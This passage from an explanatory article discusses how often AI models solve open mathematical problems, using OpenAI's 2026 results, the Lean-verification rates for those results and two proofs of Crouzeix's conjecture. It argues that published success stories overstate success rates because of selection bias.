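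The 6% would change slightly if more of the proofs turned out to be wrong. According to Leech and colleagues, by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a complete Lean proof "could have issues".

The figure is not an estimate of Jin's chances. OpenAI began training the model behind these results on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a month after Jin's preprint. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have solved fewer of the 4,000 problems in the same time. But Jin's run lasted sixteen hours and may have involved many agents, and Crouzeix's conjecture was probably easier for a model than the average problem on the list.

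Success rates also depend heavily on how people choose the problems. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. In January, Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve only about 1% to 2% of open problems with minimal human help, The Decoder reported. Models improved a great deal between January and October, but these figures don't measure how much because they cover different sets of problems.

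Jin told the model to assume that a proof exists. Of the 372 October results, 78 (about 21%) were counterexamples, so giving the same instruction for all 4,000 problems would have pointed the model in the wrong direction on those 78.

### Why success stories mislead

A single success shows that something is possible, which is why Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the striking AI results of 2026 an "existence proof". But a success is very little evidence of how often a method works, because people publish proofs and rarely announce that a model failed.

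Suppose 500 people each give a model a different open problem. If it solves one in ten, about 50 of them will succeed; if it solves one in a hundred, about five will, and the chance of at least one success is still over 99%. Newspapers can run the same story about an amateur and a famous conjecture in either case, so a reader who sees only that story has almost no way to tell which rate is the real one.

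Jin's story went through this kind of selection, so his success alone cannot show that his problem was a good choice.

Two successes on one problem are more informative. If 20 people had seriously tried Crouzeix's conjecture with the new model that month, the probability of two or more successes would be about 1.7% if each had a 1% chance, and about 93% if each had a 20% chance. The two successes are therefore a reason to think that the conjecture was well within the model's abilities, at least for users who knew the double-layer calculus.

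This calculation treats the conjecture as if someone had chosen it in advance. If 20 people worked on each of a hundred such problems, and each person had a 1% chance of success, luck alone would produce one or two pairs of proofs, and those pairs would attract attention. Alpöge's experiment partly avoids this difficulty because he used a fixed set of ten problems, all of which OpenAI's model had already solved. A different company's model solved about half of them in a day. That is far more than the 6% in October, though that model was newer, and it suggests that when one model can solve a problem, another often can too.
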